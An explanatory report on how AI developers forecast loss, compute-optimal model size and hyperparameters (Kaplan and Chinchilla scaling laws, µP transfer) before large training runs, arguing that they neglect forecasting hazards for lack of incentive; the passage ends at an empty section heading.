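# Prediction that saves compute and prediction of hazards at frontier AI developers

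## Training runs, loss and the question at issue

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, by training neural networks, which takes a long time and a lot of money. Before paying for a large training run, they estimate how big the model should be, which settings will suit it and how well it will predict text at the end. They put much less effort into forecasting whether the model will be dangerous, for instance whether it will help a novice build a weapon. One explanation is that developers make the predictions that benefit them financially. Another is that hazards are much harder to predict. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a training run is and which results follow a regular pattern.

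### What goes into a training run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "I really like chocolate" is about four tokens. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token at each position in a huge collection of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the network that store what the model has learned. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

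Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Chinchilla, that means 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) reports that training budgets for language models have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times Chinchilla's compute, with projected growth of five times a year.

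Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example of a model that is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 0.25, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, certainty would give zero, and a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. If a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.2, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect guessing.

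Developers measure loss on text kept out of the training data, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Small differences in loss can matter. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and used a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.156 means that the typical probability assigned to the right token (the geometric mean) rises by about 17%, and a fall of 0.022 means that it rises by about 2%. Losses can be compared only on the same text, because some kinds of writing are much easier to predict than others.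 A loss of 0.8 on one collection and 1.9 on another does not show which model is better.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer picks before training, not values that the model learns. They include the learning rate, the batch size (how much text goes into each correction) and the width and depth of the network. The learning rate determines how far each correction moves a parameter. In the simplest training rule, the algorithm multiplies the learning rate by the slope of the loss and subtracts the result from the parameter. If a parameter is at 0.50 and the slope is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.48 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.30. Steps that are too small waste compute, and ones that are too large overshoot and can ruin the run. The settings also interact, so a developer cannot safely tune them one at a time. Even five hyperparameters with four candidate values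 each give 1,024 combinations.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards to shape how the model solves tasks and behaves. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Even an exact forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted this difference in capability. Post-training used to contribute less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and on multiple-choice questions the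 base model did as well on average as the post-trained one.

### Why a large run is close to a single decision

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers do not repeat a run of this size many times to find the best hyperparameters. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it is typically feasible to train such models only once. OpenAI gave the same reason for its work on prediction, saying that extensive tuning of the model itself was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's.

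A developer who gets the model's size or settings wrong still uses the compute for the whole run. The best-known case is Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens. After Gopher had been trained, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of the same compute would have been a model about four times smaller, trained on about four times as much text. They built Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. A model with too many parameters also needs more arithmetic for every answer it gives. Other developers had made similar choices when they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

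Mistakes are easier to correct in post-training than in pretraining. Post-training takes less compute, and developers typically alternate between applying a technique and testing the result until the model meets their specification. If a round goes badly, they can go back to the same base model and try again, so they have less need to predict the result beforehand. They cannot retry pretraining in this way, and forecasting became an established practice there.

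### The bitter lesson

This habit seems to conflict with a common belief in the field that deep learning advances by experiment and scale, not by prior theory. People often draw this belief from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use ever more computation win in the end, by a large margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had tried to build their own understanding of the subject into the machine, and search or learning on a much larger scale overtook them. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to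 approaches relying on computation. *The Better Lesson?* says that in practice people often apply the lesson as a general wariness of clever mathematics in model design. Sutton's essay has a narrower subject, which is putting human knowledge of chess or phonemes into a system, and it does not discuss whether anyone can forecast the result of a training run.

The belief is roughly accurate as a description of daily work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for theory, but even they write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They also name more systematic methods that already guide practice, including scaling laws (fitted formulas linking loss to model size, data and compute) and the transfer of hyperparameters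 from small models to large ones.

Neither of these needs a deep theory. Nobody knows why loss falls along the particular curve it does, as Simon and colleagues say. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that hyperparameter transfer drastically reduces the compute needed for tuning, although the reasons it works so well remain poorly understood. Zhao (2026) notes more generally, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. An engineer can therefore be sceptical of theory and still rely on forecasts every week. In this report, "prior prediction" means any forecast that a developer makes before the event, whether it is based on a theory or on a curve fitted to small experiments.

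### The argument and two explanations

A hazard prediction is a forecast, made before a model is trained or released, of a harmful ability or behaviour that it will have. Testing a finished model for the same ability is different. In the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. By then, the models were already trained. With a hazard prediction, the developers would have had some information about this risk while they could still change the data, the size of the run or the release date.

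The argument about why developers make so few such predictions runs as follows.

1. Developers rely on prior prediction where it saves compute.
2. So they do not reject prior prediction as such.
3. They nevertheless neglect the prediction of hazards.
4. So this neglect needs an explanation other than a general distrust of prediction.
5. The likeliest explanation is that developers have too little incentive to predict hazards.

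Steps 1 and 3 are claims about what companies do, which readers can check against what the companies have published. Step 2 rules out the explanation that the bitter lesson might seem to offer, that the field does not believe in working things out ahead of time. Step 5 is a judgment that incentives explain the neglect better than the alternatives do, the main alternative being ignorance. It does not follow logically from the other steps.

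The alternative, which we call the epistemic explanation, is that hazards go unpredicted because nobody yet knows how to predict them well. Failures of serious, well-funded attempts at prediction would support it, as would outside researchers with no product to protect doing no better than the companies. The strongest evidence would be that developers cannot foresee even the abilities they badly want to know about, such as whether the next model will do a programmer's work well enough to sell. The explanation also has some general support. Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that follow simple laws are typically averages over many parameters or examples, and that most large-scale statistics follow no simple law, or seem to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, but a hazard may depend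 on one narrow skill that hardly affects that average.

The incentive explanation is that developers don't predict hazards because they gain too little from knowing them. Good evidence for this would be a working prediction method that a company could easily afford but didn't use. Other evidence would be hazard forecasts appearing soon after a law or a large customer required them, or clear signs that developers would train and release the same model regardless of the forecast. Low spending on hazard prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company might spend little either because it doesn't care about the answer or because it has good reason to think that spending more wouldn't produce one.

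The two explanations can both be true, and each can reinforce the other. A company that expects to gain little from hazard forecasts will not fund the experiments that would teach it how to make them, and as long as the forecasts are poor it has little to gain from them. The absence of forecasts alone is therefore almost useless for deciding between the two explanations. Cases with only one obstacle are more useful. If developers have a strong incentive to foresee some ability and still cannot, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Incentives are the more likely obstacle when someone has shown how to foresee a hazard from small models and developers still don't do it.

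The GPT-4 report contains evidence for each side. OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, but conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". It also called the accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety, and said it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before training large models, which it hoped would become a common goal in the field. If developers have since tried this for dangerous abilities and got poor results, that favours the epistemic explanation, but if they have hardly tried, the next step is to find out why.

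## Choosing model size and data before the run

A developer usually knows its compute budget before it decides how to use it, because it knows how many chips it will have and for how long. It then has to divide the budget between model size and the amount of training text. A larger model can store more information from the text, but each token takes more compute to process, so the same budget covers less text. Researchers call a split compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Since developers have enough compute for only one full-scale run, they test different splits on small models and extrapolate to the full scale.

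### What a budget buys

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token is written C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Almost all of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. The correction takes another four because, for each matrix, the algorithm computes how the loss depends on the parameters and how it depends on the incoming numbers. It needs the second result to correct the previous layer.

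This count leaves out part of attention, the step in which each token uses information from the tokens before it. According to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, including that part would raise the count by a fraction of about n/(12w), where n is the number of tokens the model handles at once and w is its width. For a model as wide as Chinchilla (8,192) that handles 2,048 tokens at once, the increase is 2%. At 100,000 tokens it would be about 100%, so the factor of 6 is much too low for training on very long documents.

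A single number can represent a model's size because the model's shape matters little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and saw only slight changes in loss. Once the budget C is fixed, the developer only has to choose N, because D must then be C/(6N).

### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. With enough data, loss followed a power law in model size, N, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. From fits like this one, they calculated that as the compute budget, C, grows, the best N rises as C^0.73 and the best amount of data, D, only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

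Developers followed this advice. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By 2022 the largest dense model, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's.

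### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same question using more than 400 models. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The researchers estimated the exponent on C in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes one method that holds model sizes fixed. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then recorded the model size of the run with the lowest loss. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, these sizes lie near a straight line. Its slope, 0.50, is the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

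Another method uses equal-compute curves, often called IsoFLOP curves. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" set nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and used each to train models of many sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that every run in a group used the same compute. The losses in each group form a valley when plotted against model size, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have seen too little text. The paper fitted a parabola to each valley to find the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a line with a slope of 0.49 to the nine results on logarithmic axes.

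The last method puts all the final losses into a single formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A computer search finds the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. It gives large misses less weight than ordinary least squares would, so that a few odd runs do not distort the result. This method gave an exponent of 0.46.

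All three results are close to 0.5 and far from 0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text, so the ratio of text to parameters stays the same. That ratio, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, became the field's rule of thumb.

### Solving for the optimum

The formula is useful because anyone can solve it for the best split. Replacing D by C/(6N) leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

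L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side how much it falls for the same percentage increase in text. If one were larger, the developer could move compute towards it and get a lower loss for the same money. Substituting for D again and solving for N gives

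N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

For example, Hoffmann and colleagues give Gopher's budget as C = 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponent is therefore 0.28/0.62, or 0.452, and G is 1.34. With these values, the best model has about 32 billion parameters, and dividing 9.6 × 10²² by that number gives 3.0 trillion training tokens. That is 93 tokens per parameter, far more than 20, and Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, not 32 billion.

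In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out what had gone wrong. They did not have the data, so they recovered the results from the position and colour of each dot in a figure in the original paper. Fitting the formula to 240 of these runs, they got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the exponent is 0.513, G is 0.12, and the best use of the same budget is 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. That is 18 tokens per parameter, close to what DeepMind did.

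Rounding explains part of the gap. The original estimate of β was 0.2849, but the published text gives 0.28, and raising 100 billion to a power that is off by 0.0049 changes the answer by 13%. The search also stopped before reaching the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

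The re-fit can also be used to calculate how much compute each choice wastes. In this table, the waste is the share of compute that the developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split between model size and data.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss by the re-fit | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 1.981 | 20% |
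| Published constants, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.978 | 11% |
| Re-fit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | none |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 2.000 | 50% |

Gopher's training took 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, slightly less than DeepMind's more detailed count. According to the re-fit, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 0.89 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with half as much compute.

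The losses in the table differ by less than 0.03, yet the compute differs by a factor of two. Small improvements take much more compute because the part of the loss above E falls only as the 0.18 power of compute. The loss also changes little near the best model size. A developer who picks a model twice or half the best size wastes about 16% of the compute budget. The rounded constants miss the best size by more than a factor of two and still waste only a fifth of the compute. A fairly bad forecast of the best size is therefore still very useful, which is partly why the method worked in practice despite its errors.

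### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, which used almost 200 times the largest compute budget on their equal-compute curves. Their three methods put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but it had four times as much training data and so may have seen more of the test text beforehand.

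The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also switched to a training algorithm that lowers the loss somewhat, and had changed the data mix and how text was split into tokens. There were also only two runs at this scale, and none at intermediate scales to confirm the curve. But a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained with the same compute, beat it on almost every test, and it is hard to attribute all of that improvement to the smaller changes.

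### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with the 2020 law to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which developers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a single schedule suited to long runs, so the losses they read off partway through were worse than a short run with a schedule suited to its length would have achieved. This would make training on less text look worse than it is.

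Porian and colleagues checked this by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table below shows how the exponent fell on one of their two datasets. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except the last row, which returns to a constant learning rate.

| Change | Exponent on C |
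|---|---|
| Setup of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small part of a large model's compute, but leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. The uncounted share shrinks as budgets grow, so the counted model size grows faster than the true size, and the estimated exponent for model size is too high.

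Kaplan and colleagues had given every model a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose from a very low value. That was longer than the whole ideal run for some small models, which then needed extra text to finish the warm-up. This made small models seem to need a lot of text, so the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with scale. Batch size had a similar effect. Each correction used about half a million tokens, so small models received only a few hundred corrections in total. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed changed the exponent by only 0.03.

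With the setup corrected, Porian and colleagues predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The scaling runs and tuning together used about 1/1,600 of Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla's size was already known, but the result gives an idea of how little compute a good prediction can take.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a related conclusion mostly by algebra. They began with the Chinchilla formula, removed the parameters that the 2020 study had not counted (those tied to vocabulary and text position), restricted the model sizes to the 2020 range and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the vocabulary parameters gave 0.74. Porian and colleagues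 object that this explains only part of the gap, because the well-known 0.73 was already a corrected figure. The raw result in 2020 was 0.88, and getting from there to 0.5 also requires fixing the warm-up. Both groups agree that parameter counting was a major cause of the gap and that the learning-rate schedule was not.

The 2020 error therefore had a mundane cause. Choices that hardly matter in a large model changed the slope of the line fitted to small ones. Developers relied on that line to choose model sizes for two years, and their models were several times too large.

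### When running the model also costs money

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who sells access to a model also pays for every token it processes after training. Each of these tokens takes only two operations per parameter, because no gradients are computed, but a smaller model saves compute on every token for as long as it is in use. Reinforcement learning adds to this cost before release, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task for the algorithm to score.

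The re-fit formula can quantify this trade-off. Suppose a developer wants a model half the size of the 72-billion-parameter model in the example to reach the same loss. The smaller model needs 3.3 trillion training tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, which raises training compute by 26%. In use, it needs half as much compute per token, so the compute saved equals the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens. Ten million users, each using 1,000 tokens per day, would reach that total in seven months.

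Shrinking the model further soon takes much more compute. A model a quarter of the original size would need about 24 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the original compute. At an eighth of the size, no amount of text would be enough, because the penalty for having too few parameters alone would exceed the original model's two penalties combined.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers of small and medium-sized products typically make this trade by deliberately overtraining, or using more text than the compute-optimal amount, but that the largest models in a family are still often close to compute-optimal. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which works out to about 39 tokens per parameter. The best size for a product thus depends on a forecast of how much people will use it as well as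 on the scaling law.

### When text runs short

All of this assumes the developer can get the amount of text the formula prescribes. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest budget so far, the optimum under the re-fit is roughly 36 trillion tokens. If the supply is smaller, the data penalty B/D^β stops falling, and extra parameters can reduce only the model-size penalty. With 1.33 trillion tokens, for instance, the loss cannot go below 1.89, however large the model.

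Kaplan and colleagues had already fitted a law for limited data. They found that the harm from too little text depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid it. Neither this law nor the Chinchilla formula has a term for repeated text, and every run by Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one full pass through the dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated data in 2023. Repetition can also distort a fit that doesn't account for it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset, while Porian and colleagues found 0.518. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek ran out of new text, because the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens.

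The Chinchilla formula has another weakness where text is scarce. Because it adds the two penalties together, it assumes that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, working at Meta, tested this on a published set of several hundred runs and found that larger models gain more. They proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

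L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On runs with more text than any used in the fit, the extra constant cut the average error from 1.98% to 0.88% on the published set and from 1.44% to 0.58% on Meta's own set. On runs that were larger in both model and data, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's set but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the published set.

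The additive formula is least accurate when text is very scarce or very plentiful for the size of the model. Heavily overtrained models are in the second group, so the figure of 24 trillion tokens above is less reliable than the others. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas diverge as compute budgets grow, differing by a factor of 100 at the largest scales, and that measured optima follow the new formula more closely.

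### How far to trust a fit

Discrepancies in the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts turned out not to matter for its result. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter each time. The ratio would have changed with scale if the counts had been off by a constant amount, because a constant error changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. The 2020 study had a similar error.

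Other doubts are more serious. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers often left out details needed to replicate their fits, and concluded that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. The standard search returns one set of constants, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for others that match the same data at least as well. For each of four published sets of runs, they extrapolated the different fits to 300 times the largest run and compared estimates of the compute required for a given loss. These estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from careless searching, as the standard search had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But a perfect search would not remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

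Factors like these measure the error in the compute needed to reach a predicted loss, so they don't contradict a waste of 20%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in the predicted loss becomes a very large error in the compute estimate. When the budget is fixed and the developer only has to split it between model size and data, a wide range of splits gives nearly the same loss. Even so, uncertainty about the best split can waste a lot of compute at the largest scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. At 10²⁶ FLOP, this means a model with between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters. A developer who chose one end of the range when the best ratio was at the other would waste roughly a third of the compute.

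Czech and colleagues estimated the cost of the error introduced by fitting a parabola to an equal-compute curve. The curve usually rises more steeply on one side of its minimum, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly off the true optimum, even when the data contain no noise. They read the individual runs off Llama 3's published curves and found that the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula. The difference would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Most of it came from curves on which the small runs sat mainly to one side of the optimum or barely showed a minimum. The two methods agreed almost exactly after those curves were removed, which required no new training runs.

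## Tuning a small model to set up a large one

After choosing the model's size and the amount of text, a developer still has to set the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. It can train the large model only once, so it tunes a proxy model, which is a small version that takes little compute to train, and uses the same settings for the large one. Under a standard setup this often fails, because the learning rate that suits a small network is too high for a wide one. Researchers can either set up the network using a group of rules called µP, which keep the best settings about the same at every width, or measure how the best learning rate changes across small models and extrapolate to the large one.

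### Why the best learning rate drifts

A network's width, n, is the number of values, called activations, that each layer passes to the next for every token. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network learned very badly or not at all at the rate that suited the narrowest. Language models behave similarly. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the Transformer, the usual design for language models, and found that the best rate was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024.

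The drift comes from the way sums grow with the number of terms. Each activation in a hidden layer is a weighted sum of the n activations in the layer before. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and n terms of size s add up to a total of size about s√n. Developers therefore start with weights of about 1/√n, which keeps the sum's size near 1 at any width.

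Training changes the weights in a coordinated way. Most developers use Adam, an algorithm that divides the recent average slope for each parameter by the typical size of its recent slopes. Every parameter therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its slope is steep or shallow. The direction depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, so the effects of the n changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. If the activations are about 1 in size and the learning rate is η, one step can change the sum by about nη. At a rate of 0.01, that is 2.6 for a network of width 256. For one of width 8,192 it is 82, which wrecks the network because the sum started near 1.

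Lowering the learning rate for the whole network prevents this but makes the embedding learn too slowly. The embedding is a table that turns each token into its first n activations. The network looks up each entry without adding anything together, so a step changes these activations by about η at any width. If the developer divides the learning rate by 32 to protect the hidden layers, the embedding learns 32 times more slowly. Yang and colleagues found that after one step in Transformers, changes in the output and attention scores grew with width, while changes in the embedding did not. In their tests, a very wide Transformer under standard settings did worse than the same network under µP, even with the best single learning rate for the standard settings.

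### The rules of µP

µP stands for maximal update parametrization. Yang and Hu had derived it in earlier work for a simpler training algorithm, and *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam. The derivation starts from three demands, which should hold throughout training at any width:

- The activations in every layer stay about the same size.
- The network's output does not grow with width.
- Every group of parameters changes as much as it can without making training diverge.

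The last demand gives the method its name, and it rules out a network in which some layers hardly learn.

The rules depend on how many terms each part of the network adds up and whether those terms tend to have the same sign. A hidden layer adds n terms. Its starting weights are random, so they should be about 1/√n in size. Its updates produce terms that tend to have the same sign, so the learning rate should be proportional to 1/n. The embedding doesn't add up terms, so the size of its starting weights and its learning rate should stay constant as n grows.

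The updates of the output matrix, which computes the token scores, also line up with the activations, so its learning rate is also proportional to 1/n. Its weights should start at about 1/n, smaller than the 1/√n of a hidden layer, because training the earlier layers aligns their activations with the output weights. The n terms in each token score then stop cancelling and add up to n times the size of one weight.

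µP also changes the scaling in attention. To decide how much one token should use another, the network takes a query from the first and a key from the second, each a list of d numbers, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Standard practice divides this sum by √d, which is right for unrelated lists. Queries and keys become related during training, so µP divides by d instead. The matrices that produce queries and keys follow the rule for hidden layers.

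For example, suppose the best learning rate for every part of a proxy model of width 256 is 0.01, and the large model is 32 times as wide, with a width of 8,192.

| Part of the network | Starting size of weights | Learning rate (Adam) | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
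| Attention matrices | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Output matrix | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The exact hidden rate is 0.0003125. Since 8,192 × 0.0003125 and 256 × 0.01 both equal 2.56, one step changes a hidden sum by the same amount in both networks. The rules determine only how the rate changes with width, so the developer still has to find the 0.01 by trying different values on the proxy. Software usually takes one master rate and divides it by the width where the rules require. In Seo and colleagues' tests on Transformers, the best master rate under µP was 1.0 at all three widths.

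Other settings also carry over, including the starting scale of the weights and the learning-rate schedule. According to *Tensor Programs V*, settings that mainly prevent memorisation do not carry over, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

### Checking the implementation

Programmers can easily apply one of these rules to the wrong matrix, so Yang and colleagues recommend a test called the coordinate check. The programmer builds the network at several widths, trains each version for a few steps and records how much the activations in each layer have changed. In a correct implementation, the changes are about the same at every width. If they grow with width in some layer, that layer's activations will become unstable in a large model, and if they shrink, the layer will stop learning. Another test that takes little compute is to check that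 a wider network with the same settings does at least as well at every point in training, as it should under µP. Yang and colleagues confirmed this for four-layer Transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, apart from one brief period that they attributed to noise.

A network can pass the coordinate check and still not allow transfer. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design in which several queries share one key. The original µP rules passed the check, but the best learning rate drifted as the amount of sharing changed. A layer's activations change when its weights change and when its inputs change, and the changes from the inputs had hidden weight updates of the wrong size. A stricter check on the weight matrices themselves found the fault. Even with corrected rules, Chickering and colleagues found that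 transfer across different amounts of sharing was noisy, and they advise caution.

Seo and colleagues found the opposite in hybrid models, which combine attention with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Every set of rules they tried failed the coordinate check, yet the original µP rules gave the same best learning rate at every width. The check is useful for finding programming errors, but the only way to show that learning rates transfer is to compare them at two or more widths.

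Researchers can also use the rules to translate settings from a large model to a small one, which helps explain failed runs. *Tensor Programs V* describes a 6-billion-parameter model whose training repeatedly diverged, a problem that had appeared only at large scale. The researchers translated its settings to a 100-million-parameter model, which failed in the same way, and then fixed the problem by retuning the small model.

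### The comparison with GPT-3

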